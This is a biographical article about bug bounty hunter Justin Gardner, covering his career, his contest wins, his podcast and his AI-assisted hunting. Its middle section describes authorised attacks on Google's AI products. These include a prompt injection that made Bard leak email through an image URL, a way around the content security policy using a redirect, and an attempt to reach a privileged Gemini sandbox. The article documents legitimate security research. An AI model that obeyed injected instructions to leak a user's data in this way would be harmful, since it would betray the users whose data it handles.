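# Justin Gardner (Rhynorater): bug bounty hunter and podcast host

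## From a college security club to full-time bug bounty hunting

Justin Gardner, known as Rhynorater, is an American security researcher who earns a living by finding and reporting flaws in companies' software. Other hackers know him mainly for the Critical Thinking Bug Bounty Podcast, which he has hosted since January 2023, and for his results at invitation-only hacking contests. Wordfence, a company that protects WordPress websites, credits him with two top awards at such contests. In May 2025, Gardner and Thacker reported in *Critical Thinking* a win at a Google event on AI products in Tokyo. He was still hunting in June 2026, when YesWeHack interviewed him about his working methods for *How LLMs are changing Bug Bounty*.

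### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to an outsider who reports a security flaw under its published rules. Those rules give the outsider permission, without which much of the same testing would be a crime. They also set a scope, which defines the websites and apps that hackers may attack and the kinds of flaw the organisation wants to hear about. The hunter picks a target within the scope, looks for a flaw and writes a report detailed enough for a stranger to reproduce it. Staff then validate the report by repeating the steps, checking whether someone else has already reported the flaw, and grading its severity. A duplicate report usually earns nothing. Payment comes last, and its timing varies. IssueHunt, in *#1 Bug Bounty Platform in Japan*, tells hunters to expect the money either at triage (the first assessment of a report) or after the company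 has fixed the problem.

Bounties depend largely on severity, so hunters have a reason to show the worst that a flaw can do. In a profile that Bugcrowd published in March 2019, Gardner gave the example of cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser as though the code belonged to the website. A hunter can prove it with a harmless pop-up and collect a modest sum. Gardner advised going further by using the flaw to load the site's change-password page in a frame, fill in a new password and press the submit button by script. The browser allows this because both pages are on the same domain. The report then describes an account takeover, which Gardner thought could raise it from a P3 to a P2 or even a P1, the most severe grade on Bugcrowd's scale. To reduce the risk of a duplicate, he suggested filing the bare report at once, promising an exploit, and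 adding it later in a comment.

Bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run these programmes for other organisations. They also hold live hacking events, where selected hackers test a sponsor's products for a limited time and compete for rank as well as money. The basic tool in both is a web proxy, which lets a tester read and change the traffic between browser and website. For example, a tester might change the account number in a request to see whether the server returns another customer's data.

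In *Justin Gardner*, a pitch for a guest spot on a business podcast, Gardner defined a full-time bug bounty hunter as someone paid for each vulnerability and "not the time spent". Others were making a living this way well before he tried it. MIT Technology Review has described bounty hunting as "something of an emerging occupation" and told the story of Evan Ricafort, whose first bounty was $50 and who made hunting a full-time career in 2014.

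Bug bounty platforms need a steady supply of skilled people who will work on those terms, and one way to attract them is to publish interviews with successful hunters. Most public information about Gardner's early career comes from such interviews by HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and he has been an ambassador for both. The dates and ages in them are his own recollections, so agreement between the interviews shows that he tells the story consistently but doesn't independently confirm it.

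### Early hacking, and a break from it

Gardner has given at least three accounts of how he started. In the 2019 profile, he started at about 12 by learning to get around parental controls. In HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, from about January 2023, he first credited an older neighbour who was a "black hat" (a hacker who breaks the law), then said it might have been the parental controls, which he wanted to get around at 12 or 13 to have more time for the online game RuneScape. In a second Bugcrowd profile, from about spring 2025, he started at 9, when a friend began teaching him about programming and computers.

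These accounts conflict less than they seem to. He says he was introduced to computers and code at 9 and began to break things with them at about 12, the age also given in his podcast pitch. The programming dates are harder to reconcile. The 2019 profile says he was teaching himself Python, Java and C++ by 14 and doesn't mention earlier lessons. Perhaps the lessons at 9 covered little.

He then went through an illicit period, when he read and posted on hacking forums, moderated the Python section of one, and wrote his own malware. He told HackerOne that he gave this up at 15; the later Bugcrowd profile gives his age as 16, a minor discrepancy for a memory that old. His reasons for stopping also changed. According to Bugcrowd's 2019 write-up, he had no safe place to practise and took a break rather than risk doing something illegal. Four years later, Gardner said more bluntly that he "caught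 a conscience" about the money he was costing people and the frustration he was causing them. That account concedes that there were victims and is less flattering to him, which is some reason to prefer it, but both accounts rest on his word alone.

He kept programming through the break. Wordfence (2024) calls him a former developer in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, but he doesn't mention that job in his longer interviews. Since he describes penetration testing as his first full-time job, the PHP work was probably part-time or freelance.

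### Tommy DeVoss and the first job

Gardner returned to hacking in college, where he founded a cybersecurity club. In 2017 Tommy DeVoss, who hacks as dawgyg, spoke to the club about bug bounties. Gardner told HackerOne that the day "changed my life forever", and he repeats the story in every long interview.

DeVoss was well placed to persuade a former teenage black hat. The FBI arrested him at 19 for breaking into US government and military systems, as he recounted in The Daily Swig's *As long as people are the ones writing code*. He left jail in 2008, worked in software development and started hunting bounties in 2016, only about a year before he visited the club. He lived in Richmond, Virginia, where Gardner was also living by 2019. By that year DeVoss had earned a million dollars in bounties, according to johnk's *Hacker Spotlight*, a HackerOne profile. Gardner says DeVoss mostly spoke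 openly to the students about his own bugs, and also argued that bounty reports make a portfolio employers can inspect. The two have stayed in touch. In March 2026 DeVoss was the guest on Critical Thinking's *Episode 164*, which revisits how he brought Gardner into the field.

Gardner's bounty portfolio soon helped him find work. By the age of 21, straight out of college, he had a job as a penetration tester, someone whom clients hire to attack their systems for an agreed period and fee. He told Bugcrowd that getting the job would have been very difficult without bounties; recruiters had approached him after he listed his bounty work on LinkedIn. Bugcrowd, as a bounty platform, has an interest in telling students this, but the account is plausible. By March 2019 he had been in the job for a year, which places its start in early 2018. He hunted for bugs on the side, in hours he set aside each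 week. He was already part of the live-event scene, and HackerOne's publicity for h1-702, a 2018 event that paid out more than $500,000, included a video interview with him. In the 2019 profile, he estimated that bounties had given him a head start of about "an extra 100K".

### Japan, and what "full-time" meant

In the 2025 Bugcrowd interview, Gardner said that hacking had given him "complete geographic, financial, and time freedom since 2020". But he told HackerOne that he had joined a company in Tokyo during a stay in Japan that covered much of the same period. Both statements can be true only if "full-time" means different things in different years.

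He has not published the exact dates of his stay in Japan. He bought a house in 2019, lived in it for about six months and then left, so he moved between the middle of 2019 and the middle of 2020. He stayed for a year and nine months, which puts his return between spring 2021 and spring 2022. A podcast listing on Chartable from November 2023 describes him as having hunted full-time for about four years, or since roughly the end of 2019. He probably left for Japan and ended his penetration testing job around the turn of that year. The periods below are based on that estimate and could be off by some months.

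| Period | Main occupation | Place of bounty hunting |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2018 | College student | Starts after DeVoss's talk |
| Early 2018 to about the end of 2019 | Penetration tester | Set hours each week, beside the job |
| Most of 2020 | Language student in Japan | Probably on his own account, outside class |
| About late 2020 to late 2021 | Work for a company in Tokyo | Through the company |
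| From the return to Virginia | Self-employed hunter | Main occupation |

The language school took five hours a day, plus a couple of hours of homework. He quit after nine months, when the Tokyo company took him on, partly because the job let him stay in the country longer. He described the work as "essentially doing bug bounty through that company", with caveats he did not spell out, and added that he was still doing the same thing as before. That last remark is the best evidence that he had been hunting while at school. He did not name the company or say whether he drew a salary or kept the bounties, so it is unclear whether this year meets his own definition of a full-time hunter.

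Gardner seems to have left ordinary salaried testing in 2020. Hunting was his main occupation from about then, but he was also a full-time student for most of that year and worked through someone else's business for perhaps a year afterward. He also earned income by renting out his Virginia house while he was away. If full-time hunting means working for himself, with no school and no company, he began when he returned in 2021 or early 2022. InfoconDB's *Justin Gardner*, a speaker biography from about that time, describes him as a full-time bug bounty hunter who was settling back in Richmond after two years in Japan, had some experience auditing smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and hoped to move into binary exploitation (attacking compiled programs). He still had other business in early 2023, when he owned two rental properties and was renovating one of them himself.

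### Ambassador and mentor

Gardner has recruited for the field much as DeVoss recruited him. By March 2019, both were Bugcrowd ambassadors in Richmond. Gardner also joined HackerOne's ambassador club in Japan and later the one in Virginia, and his HackerOne interviewer knew of nobody else who had been an ambassador in two places. An undated HackerOne list includes him as a brand ambassador for the southern United States. The clubs meet about once a quarter to hack together, and they field teams for HackerOne's Ambassador World Cup. Gardner expected to play for Virginia in 2023, after changes in his life had limited his participation the year before. Ambassadors also help with publicity, and HackerOne wants them to be "a reflection of the hackers we want the world to see".

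Gardner's HackerOne interviewer recalled that he had shown a group an exploit and given them a direct path to a bug. This was generous, because the second person to report a flaw usually earns nothing, so sharing it could have cost him the bounty.

Gardner doubts that anyone can teach hacking in the ordinary sense. He told Bugcrowd in 2025 that a mentor can guide hunters, but they meet so many kinds of systems that they have to learn quickly on their own. He teaches his students to work out an application's threat model (who should be able to see or do what), list the technically feasible attacks, and try as many as possible. For the basics, he recommends existing courses such as PortSwigger Academy. He tells people that after those courses they should expect "200–500 hours failing at hacking" before they succeed.

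At ten hours a week, that is between five months and a year without a result. The figure is a mentor's rule of thumb, not based on a count of students, and it leaves out those who put in the hours and never found anything. It may also be too low for a true beginner. Gardner had programmed for years before he started on bounties, and in 2019 he credited that background with helping him build the tools that found his bugs. The career of one mentee, So Sakaguchi, does support what Gardner says. Gardner praised him in 2023 as one of the hackers carrying on the team in Japan. In March 2025, Sakaguchi appeared on *Episode 115* of the Critical Thinking podcast, subtitled "Mentee to Career Hacker". The two discussed a Google bug that they share credit for and held a mentoring session on air.

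Gardner says working hackers still fail 99.9% of the time after their apprenticeship, so his income swings, and in some months he earns nothing. He suggests also counting it as progress when a hacker understands the target better, reads its code more fluently, or finds a "gadget", a harmless quirk that may later complete an attack. He also wishes he had learned earlier to push harder when a flaw is very close to being exploitable.

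Gardner's views on burnout have been consistent since at least 2023. A poor rank at a live event, or a company's decision to downgrade one of his bugs, used to crush him. He now keeps his self-worth separate from his results by grounding it in his Christian faith, and he recommends that hunters who don't share that faith base theirs on a steady relationship, a moral code or some measure of progress. He also takes regular breaks of several days. This advice may be less obvious to hunters than to salaried employees, because hunters have no manager and the closest thing they get to an appraisal is a stranger's verdict on their latest report.

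## Results on bounty platforms and at live hacking events

Gardner has often placed well at live hacking events. HackerOne ran the first three events in the table below and published their results. The results for the three Google events come from Gardner or his teammate Roni Carta, a bug bounty hunter known as Lupin.

| Event | Date | Gardner's result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1-2006, for PayPal (online) | June 2020 | Best team collaboration, in a team of eight | Organiser |
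| H1-2204, for PayPal (online) | April 2022 | 3rd place and two bonus awards | Organiser |
| H1-303 (Denver) | Probably May 2022 | 2nd place and most valid reports | Organiser |
| Google LLM bugSWAT (Las Vegas, then remote) | June to September 2023 | 3rd place | Teammate |
| Google bugSWAT (Las Vegas) | August 2024 | Most Valuable Hacker, with Carta | Both winners |
| Google AI event (Tokyo) | By mid-May 2025 | Most Valuable Hacker, in a team | Gardner's podcast |

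The June 2020 event drew 61 hackers from 13 countries, who earned over $770,000 in two weeks, according to HackerOne's *PayPal is our Virtual Pal*. Gardner's seven teammates included Joel Margolis (teknogeek), who later co-hosted the podcast with him. Gardner was probably at language school in Japan that June, so he seems to have kept hunting during his studies.

In April 2022 he came third in a field of 52 at PayPal's virtual live hacking event. HackerOne's *PayPal's Third LHE Brings Top Global Hackers to the Virtual Stage* also lists him for the most valid reports outside PayPal's focus areas and for a share of the prize for the most creative submission. HackerOne then held its first in-person event in two years, in Denver. Its *Hacking in Sun and Snow H1-303 Colorado* records that he filed the most valid reports there but finished second to yassineaboukir. HackerOne bases its placings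 mainly on bounties, so the winner probably earned more from fewer reports. Winning two prizes for volume in one spring suggests that he looks for many bugs rather than relying on one big one.

Other hackers won Most Valuable Hacker (MVH), the top award at many live events, at all three of these. But Wordfence's *Vulnerability Researchers* (2023) credited Gardner with two MVH awards by December 2023. It didn't name the events, which remain unidentified. Google's 2023 contest wasn't one of them, because Gardner came third there. Wordfence was promoting a podcast episode that featured its own bounty programme, so the count may well have come from Gardner. The count is plausible given his placings, and if it is right, his Google wins in 2024 and 2025 bring his total to at least four.

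Leaderboard ranks are a weaker guide to skill than event results, because they depend on how much a hunter reports to each company and shift as other people file reports. Gardner's profile on Wordfence's leaderboard for WordPress flaws, *Rhynorater*, ranks him 896th of all time, with three discoveries. The rank dates from some time after 15 April 2024, when he submitted a flaw there, and mostly reflects how seldom he looks for bugs in WordPress. Live events allow a fairer comparison because everyone attacks the same products over the same period, though only among the people the organiser invited.

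His earnings are harder to establish. The "extra 100K" he mentioned in 2019 covers only the early years. He has since reviewed his results on the podcast each winter, covering 2023 with Margolis in Critical Thinking's *Hacker Stats 2023 & 2024 Goals* (2023), 2024 alone in Critical Thinking's *2024 Hacker Stats & 2025 Goals* (2025), and 2025 with two co-hosts in Critical Thinking's *2025 Hacker Stats & 2026 Goals* (2026). The episode descriptions mention goals and statistics but give no sums.

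### Chaining flaws in the browser

Gardner told Bugcrowd in 2025 that he can work on websites, mobile apps, source code, networks and connected devices, but that his passion is client-side vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit in the user's browser. He finds chaining them "irresistible". Browsers apply many separate rules about which site may load, read or send what, so a serious attack often requires several flaws used in sequence. The password-change trick he described in 2019 is a short chain.

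In the same interview, he named client-side path traversal (CSPT) as the threat people were overlooking. He had "no doubt" that within five years (by about 2030) it would replace cross-site request forgery (CSRF) as one of the main client-side vulnerability classes.

In a CSRF attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. For example, the request might change the email address on the visitor's account at a shop. The browser attaches the login cookie automatically, so the shop treats the request as genuine. Two common defences are for the shop to require a secret token that only its own pages contain, and for the browser to withhold the cookie from requests that start on another site.

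CSPT can get around both, because the request starts on the shop's own page. Many pages run a script that builds the path of another request from a value in the page's address, such as an item number. If the script doesn't check the value, an attacker can write a link that replaces the item number with text containing the notation for moving up a folder. The request then goes to a different function on the same server. When the victim opens the link, the shop's script sends that request with the cookie and often the token.

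Gardner's reasoning is sound, because defences against CSRF do little to stop CSPT. But an attacker who uses CSPT usually controls only the path of the request. The attacker also has to find, on each site, a server function that does something harmful when it receives a request built for another purpose. CSPT might therefore overtake CSRF mainly because CSRF dies out, without ever becoming as common as CSRF once was. Gardner didn't say what measure he would use to compare them.

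### Email through an image: Google's 2023 event

Gardner's best-documented reward for his knowledge of browser rules came at one of Google's invitation-only live hacking events, known as bugSWAT. The 2023 contest, LLM bugSWAT, covered products built on large language models. It had fewer than 20 places, according to *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024). Gardner got one, and so did Joseph Thacker (rez0), who now hosts the podcast with him. Thacker brought Carta in as a guest in August, when Google's bounty team took a hotel suite in Las Vegas for a day. Hackers there could describe an idea to an engineer, who would check the source code and tell them whether to keep going, whereas bounty hunters ordinarily have to guess.

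Thacker and Carta found the bugs that Carta describes from this stage. Thacker had already found that Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini, would describe a picture uploaded by another user if an attacker supplied the picture's internal path. Bard was good at reading text in images, so photographed documents were also at risk. Thacker and Carta then found that they could slow down a server behind Google Cloud's control panel. The server checked a signature on each query and repeated the check for every extra copy of the signature. Ten copies took about a second, and a million took 109 seconds. Google, which had approved the heavier tests, paid $1,000 for the report and another $5,000 as the award for the event's coolest bug.

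They earned another $1,000 because Thacker asked whether an outsider could forge the signatures. The engineer who checked found that the signing key was an ordinary sentence written into the source code. Google's staff debated in front of the hackers whether that deserved a bounty.

In September, after Google had extended the contest to the end of the month, Gardner and Carta decided to attack Bard together while they were in Japan for a PayPal event run by HackerOne. They searched its JavaScript but made no progress. Then Thacker told them that Google had connected Bard to Gmail, Docs and Drive, a change announced 20 minutes earlier.

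Carta noticed that Bard's replies could include formatting, and wondered whether they could also include images. A browser displays an image by requesting it from a web address, which can carry extra text. If a prompt gets Bard to copy an email into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the browser sends the email to the attacker when it tries to load the image, without the user clicking on anything.

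The first attempt failed because the attacker's server was not on Bard's content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load material. Carta thought this had ruined the idea, but Gardner reread the list and saw that it included a domain that Google's cloud customers use for their own servers. He set up a server there and wrote a small program to receive the text, while Carta worked on the prompt. Bard then rejected any prompt that mentioned the domain. Gardner, who had got past such policies before, found an approved Google address that would forward the browser to his server. After one more adjustment to the prompt, the email arrived.

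Google paid $20,000 for the report, plus $1,337 for the third-coolest bug of the event.

The attack relies on prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. In Carta's demonstration, however, the instructions are typed into the user's own chat. To steal another user's data, an attacker would have to deliver the instructions another way, such as in an email or shared document that Bard reads for the user. Carta's account is weaker on this step than on how the data gets out.

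Thacker had meanwhile found much the same flaw with Johann Rehberger and Kai Greshake, using Google Docs instead of email. Carta says the two groups had not shared their findings and the other group's exploit went a little further. Both groups found the flaw soon after Google released the feature, so a criminal could have found it too.

According to Carta, Thacker finished first, Carta second and Gardner third, and the three friends earned $50,000 between them. The sums above total $28,337. Carta doesn't itemise the rest or explain how they divided the shared bounties, so Gardner's earnings can't be worked out from the $50,000. Carta describes only one bug that Gardner worked on. Gardner's third place may be due largely to that bug, unless he filed others that Carta left out.

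### Gemini's code sandbox, 2024

Gardner and Carta returned to Las Vegas for bugSWAT in August 2024 and this time won Most Valuable Hacker (MVH). Carta (2025) writes in *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* that they won the award for finding a new flaw in Gemini. The finding was a leak of internal data definitions, which is less dramatic than the title suggests.

Google had given Gardner and Carta early access to the next Gemini update, which could run Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the systems around it. Escaping the sandbox could earn $100,000, but Carta knew of nobody who had done it. At the suggestion of someone on Google's security team, they stayed inside the sandbox and looked for data that should not have been there.

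The web page let them replace Gemini's code with their own, so they wrote a script to list the sandbox's files. One of them was a 579 MB program. The sandbox had no internet connection and hung when they tried to print the whole file on screen, so they printed it in pieces of about 10 MB, using the Caido web proxy to send the requests in bulk. Carta remembers falling asleep on the keyboard at 3 a.m. while Gardner carried on.

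After reassembling and unpacking the file, they found directories of Python code from Google's internal repository. Some of it handled Gemini's calls to services such as Google Flights, and one file contained a string that seemed intended to detect anyone dumping the script. Google's security team had cleared this code for public exposure well before launch, although it looked like a major leak. The code ran the sandbox and its tools, and Carta does not report finding the language model itself.

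They then tried to get more access. For some questions, Gemini plans a series of steps, writes code for them and runs it in a sandbox that can call other Google services. The sandbox that users could open directly had no such access. Gardner and Carta thought that a prompt injection aimed at the planning stage might get them into the sandbox that had it, and with help from Google's team this occasionally seemed to work. They hoped to read files on Google's internal systems from there, which would have been a bug of the highest severity. Google investigated and found that code in the sandbox could not reach the function they wanted to use.

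Along with the approved code, the 579 MB file they already had contained internal definitions of the data formats Google's systems use to exchange messages. One listed the categories Google uses to classify user data, and others dealt with credentials and permissions. None held any user data, but Google treats the definitions as highly confidential. Carta explains that Google had reviewed the contents of the sandbox, but an automated step in the build process adds security definitions to any program that appears to need them, and it added them to this one unnecessarily. Google had therefore leaked confidential information, but Gardner and Carta showed no way to use it to reach anyone's data.

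Carta published this account seven months after the event, but he and Gardner had already discussed their MVH win in an episode released on 15 August 2024 by the podcast that Gardner and Thacker would later host together. Both sources come from the winners. However, Carta congratulates the other finishers by name, including one who came close to first place, which would be strange to do in public if he had not won. His account is good evidence for the technical details because it includes code and file listings that Google's engineers could easily contradict. It is weaker evidence for why the judges chose the pair. Carta attributes the award to this one bug and doesn't state a payout, and only Google can say how it scored the event.

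### Tokyo, 2025

There is less public information about the third Google result. The description of Critical Thinking's *We Won Google's AI Hacking Event in Tokyo*, an episode released on 15 May 2025, introduces the hosts, Gardner and Thacker, as MVH winners. Carta and Ciarán Cotter, a hacker known as Monke, join them for a "winners roundtable", and the running order includes a segment on team strategies. These four were probably the winning team, though the description doesn't list its members.

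Another guest, Zak Bennett, works at Google and discussed his job and the company's AI hacking event. The victory is fairly certain, because a Google employee probably wouldn't have joined an episode with that title if someone else had won. Google would have to confirm the official team and how much it paid them.

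## The Critical Thinking podcast and the Caido web proxy

Gardner started the podcast because he wanted a show about bug bounties to listen to. He told HackerOne in early 2023 that others had tried to make one and stopped after a couple of episodes. He could find only one comparable podcast, and its makers recommended his from the first day.

Gardner chose Joel Margolis (teknogeek), his teammate at the 2020 PayPal event, as co-host. Margolis had recently helped him with a bug, and Gardner liked how absorbed Margolis could become in a strange technical problem. Margolis had also been an application security engineer at companies including Uber and Tinder. Engineers in that job have to fix the flaws that hunters report, and Gardner wanted "that other side of the table" so the show could cover fixes as well as attacks.

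Gardner and Margolis released the first episode on 9 January 2023. It ran for about 50 minutes, and the second for an hour and a quarter. The show had reached Episode 179 by 18 June 2026, an average of about one episode a week.

Margolis stepped down as regular co-host in Episode 100, *8 Fav Bugs of 2024, Farewell Joel, Hello Shift*, released on 5 December 2024. Thacker had taken over by 2 January 2025, when the notes to Episode 104 listed him and Gardner as the hosts. In Episode 143, on 9 October 2025, Gardner announced Brandyn Murtagh (gr3pme) as a third host. Murtagh had talked on the show a week earlier about his move to full-time hunting.

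All three were still hosting in June 2026, though not always together. Thacker and Murtagh have made episodes without Gardner, and each has hosted one without the other. About 20 of the 51 episodes from 128 to 178 feature an outside guest. The rest are mostly news, technique and stories from the hosts' own hunting. One guest, Nick Copi, explained how he had hacked the podcast.

### A typical episode

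Episode 174, *Saving Bug Bounty Programs + AMPScript, tessl & GPT-5.5*, came out on 14 May 2026 and lasts 70 minutes. It opens with an advertisement and a short news segment. Gardner and Thacker then take turns explaining other researchers' work and describing bugs of their own.

Before the technical part, Gardner admitted that he had burned out. He had said on an earlier episode that he was past burnout, but then he hacked at three overlapping live events and tried to match the hours of a fellow competitor, Mathias Karlsson. He gave up sleep to do it, and afterwards he didn't want to hack or record. This qualifies his earlier advice, because a settled sense of self-worth had not protected him from working too much.

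The longest segment, about 16 minutes, covered an attack by the security company Searchlight Cyber on Salesforce Marketing Cloud, which companies use to send bulk email. Customers write email templates in AMPScript, a language that runs on Salesforce's servers. The researchers found that the servers evaluated email subject lines twice, so text an outsider supplied could run as code on the second pass.

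Thacker had found a similar bug with two other hackers about a year before. Their code had to fit into a first-name field limited to 50 characters, so it fetched a longer script from their own server and ran it. The service then sent them an email whose greeting included the name of every user in the database.

Gardner took the cryptography. Marketing emails often have a link for viewing the message in a browser, and here an encrypted value in the link determined which message appeared. Salesforce's servers still accepted an older format of that value, which used a method of encryption called CBC. CBC splits a message into blocks. To decrypt a block, the server runs it through a decryption function, D, and then combines the result with the previous encrypted block by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and leaves the first unchanged if the second is all zeros. The first block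 has no predecessor, so the server uses a starting value, the IV, which the researchers didn't know. If C₁ is the first encrypted block and P₁ is its readable text, then:

P₁ = D(C₁) XOR IV

The researchers put a block of zeros in front of C₁, making C₁ the second block, so the server combined D(C₁) with zeros and returned D(C₁). They repeated this with many links. A Stack Exchange post had shown them roughly what the readable text should look like, so they could search for the one IV that turned all their results into text like that. With the IV, they could decrypt the first block of any such link.

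Gardner's more general tip was that if a tester flips a few bits in an encrypted value and the page still loads with a character or two corrupted, the server isn't checking the value for tampering. He said he had found many bugs this way. He rarely rehearses segments, but he rehearsed this one because cryptography is hard to follow by ear. Thacker closed his eyes to test whether the explanation worked without the screen. Gardner still advised listeners who wanted to understand it better to put the article into Gemini and ask questions.

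The episode is for listeners who already know what template injection is. A newcomer would get little from it without the courses Gardner recommends to beginners.

### Community and funding

The show has a server on the chat service Discord. Wordfence described it as a growing community in December 2023. Anyone can join, and subscriptions at $5, $10 and $25 add extras. According to Critical Thinking, premium subscribers get private masterclasses, tools, exploits and unredacted bug reports. The reports may be the most useful of these to a working hunter, since companies often black out the details that show how someone found a flaw.

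Two more projects date from about the start of 2025, when Critical Thinking linked to both in the notes to an episode that opened with announcements for the year. The Critical Research Lab has its own website, and the show gave an update on it that September. The second project is a group for full-time hunters, now called the Full-Time Hunter's Guild. Applicants must meet set criteria, and Gardner says members have a verified record of high performance.

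In May 2026, in the advertisement that opens Episode 174, Gardner launched a penetration testing group in which the hosts test a client's systems and bring in guild members whose skills suit the job. Thacker and Murtagh had devoted Episode 154 to this kind of business about five months earlier, including how to price the work. Penetration testing was Gardner's first job, and it appeals to bounty hunters because the client pays even if the tester finds nothing.

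Critical Thinking also has a job board. The notes for a March 2026 episode linked to a vacancy there for a product security analyst at Intigriti, a bug bounty platform.

Sponsors provide another part of the income. ThreatLocker, a security software company, sponsored four of the eight episodes from 172 to 179, and Adobe sponsored two. Adobe also offered listeners a 10% bonus on valid reports of AI flaws in two of its products if they quoted a code from the show. One of the Adobe episodes was an interview with Jim Green, a leading hunter of Adobe bugs, about how to attack an Adobe product. The sponsor therefore had an interest in the episode's subject, though the sponsorship makes sense because a company with a bounty programme wants skilled people to look at its software.

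News and advertising are harder to tell apart in the segment "This Week in Bug Bounty", which often features articles from bounty platforms. A YesWeHack link in the Episode 172 notes contains the label "sponsor-critical-thinking", so YesWeHack probably pays for at least some of its mentions.

The hosts have not published how much they earn from any of this, but it gives Gardner income that doesn't depend on finding bugs. It also gives him a commercial interest in keeping people enthusiastic about bug hunting.

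### Caido

Caido is a web proxy that YesWeHack's *YesWeCaido* describes as lightweight and increasingly popular. Its Replay feature lets testers edit a request and resend it as often as they like. Match & Replace rewrites traffic according to rules. For instance, it can change a setting from "false" to "true" in every response, which may reveal a hidden feature. Testers can also build small automations, called workflows, and install other people's plugins.

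Caido says that a group of friends began the project in 2021 and that the company has grown entirely without outside investment. The company is still small, though Pratt (2026), in *Year in Review 2025*, reported that it gained 36,000 new users in 2025, doubled its user community and added five staff. Many of those users must have tried Caido and moved on, or use it only now and then, because the company reported just over 8,000 active hackers in *Hack at the speed of modern development*, a page from late 2026. The number of plugins has grown faster, from 42 at the end of 2025 to at least 84.

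Gardner took an early interest in Caido, interviewing Emile Fugulin, one of its three co-founders, on the podcast in November 2023. In August 2024, he and Carta used Caido to copy the large file out of Gemini's sandbox. Critical Thinking's *Explore every episode of the podcast Critical Thinking* lists an episode from about the same month devoted to brainstorming plugins that a proxy like Caido could have.

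### Shift, and Gardner's tie to the company

Four months later, at the end of Episode 100, the podcast announced its own plugin, Shift, which connects Caido to a large language model. The user presses a keyboard shortcut and types an instruction in ordinary English. The plugin sends the instruction to the model along with the request on screen, and the model then operates Caido's features. The episode's title calls Shift the "Cursor of Hacking", after a code editor that works similarly.

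Most of the examples in *Shift*, Caido's public documentation for the plugin, are chores. A tester can paste in a block of scrambled JavaScript and have the model work out what data the server expects and write the request body. Other commands add the current website to the scope, generate a list of words to try, or capitalise the second letter of every parameter. A later addition, Shift Agents, lets users set up small agents for longer jobs, such as exploiting an XSS flaw or getting past a firewall.

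Caido bought Shift in July 2025. Fugulin (2025) announced in *Shift Acquisition* that the plugin was now free for paying Caido customers and that existing paid subscriptions to Shift were cancelled. He also promised to let users connect it to their chosen AI provider with their own account keys, so that Caido would have no access to their data. This matters to bounty hunters, whose traffic can contain login cookies and details of unfixed flaws. Pratt reported that users could use their own keys by the end of the year.

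Thacker joined Caido as an adviser on AI as part of the deal, so he was almost certainly one of Shift's makers. He has continued to work with Caido. In *Announcing AI-driven Caido*, Thacker (2026) introduced a package he had developed with Caido's team that lets coding agents (language models that write and run code over many steps) send their requests through the proxy. Many hackers' agents had been sending requests with their own scripts, which made it hard for a person to repeat and check what the agents had done.

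Gardner probably helped make Shift too. The description of Episode 100 calls it a tool "we've been working on", and the only other regular host was leaving that day. But "we" could refer to the wider podcast team, and Fugulin's announcement doesn't mention Gardner or name the plugin's owners. If Gardner was a part-owner, he would have received a share of the sale price, which Caido has not disclosed.

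His role at Caido is better documented. The company's website lists him as an adviser, alongside Thacker and the three founders. He may have held the post before the sale, which would explain why the announcement welcomed only Thacker. NorthSec, a security conference in Montreal, billed him as "Advisor, Caido" for a workshop that taught Caido and covered Shift. His biography there credits him with three MVH awards. This fits the period between his Google win in August 2024 and his Tokyo win, which came by May 2025, and suggests the workshop was in spring 2025, unless he reused an old biography.

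Neither Caido nor Gardner appears to have said whether the role comes with pay or shares. Caido has no outside investors, so Gardner is unlikely to have bought a stake as an ordinary investor. He could still have received shares in return for advice, which is common at small software companies.

He has kept recommending Caido. In August 2025 he gave a talk at the DEF CON hacking conference on becoming a Caido "power user". Conference Intel's *Becoming a Caido Power User*, a summary with an AI-written review, reports that he credited the tool with changing his method and improving his results, and that he had used it daily before becoming an adviser. A few weeks later he spent Episode 138 on his favourite Caido tools and how he uses them.

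Both conference listings state his role, so he was not hiding it. The short summary of Episode 138 doesn't mention it, though he may well have done so on air. His enthusiasm looks genuine, because he was using and promoting Caido before any known connection with the company. But a listener choosing a proxy should treat his praise since about 2025 as coming from an insider who may have made money from the sale of Shift.

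## Hunting with AI tools in 2025 and 2026

By June 2026, Gardner was making heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in his hunting. In an interview dated 30 June, he told YesWeHack that he trusted Claude over other models "by a long shot", though he had heard good things about OpenAI's Codex. He also used Gemini for quick questions and Cursor for editing code. These choices may have changed since. Thacker had added Codex to his own setup in May.

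### Sessions, skills and a validator

Gardner uses one command to open four Claude Code sessions side by side in his terminal, and they run while he tests the target by hand. He hasn't explained how he divides the work among them, but one session could read a site's JavaScript while another writes a test script, so he doesn't have to stop and wait. He probably had this setup by April, because the title of a Critical Thinking episode about a live hacking event in South Korea includes "Claude Code + Tmux". Tmux is a program that splits a terminal into panes.

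In a separate system that runs without Gardner, Claude Code constantly attacks targets he has picked in advance. Hunters call this a hackbot. Thacker built a different one with a hacker called JD, and the security newsletter tl;dr sec has described it. The two hosts swap notes, and Gardner often messages Thacker to ask exactly how he does something. Gardner had solved at least one problem differently from Thacker and JD, and wanted to compare the results.

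Gardner also has custom skills, which are files of instructions that an agent opens when a task calls for them. His cover hacking in general, operating Caido, analysing JavaScript, and setting up servers from configuration files. In Episode 174 of Critical Thinking, Thacker explained how easily an agent can fail to open a skill when it should. Until Claude Code opens a skill, it has only the title and a short description. Thacker had written some descriptions over several lines, in a format that lost everything after the first line. He found the fault with a tool that writes requests that should trigger a skill, counts how often the agent opens it, and rewrites the description. For more than half of the skills in his hackbot, the rate at which the agent opened them rose from about 10% to 85%. Such failures are hard to notice because the agent carries on without the instructions.

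The remaining part of Gardner's setup is a validator agent, which checks possible findings to reduce the false alarms that reach him. He didn't give its error rate, but even a good validator would leave him work to do. As an invented example, suppose the hackbot produces 200 possible flaws in a week, of which 10 are real. A validator that rejects 95% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones would pass on nine real flaws and nine or ten false ones. Gardner would have about 19 findings to check instead of 200, but if he submitted them all unread, about half of his reports would be wrong.

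### What changed after 2025

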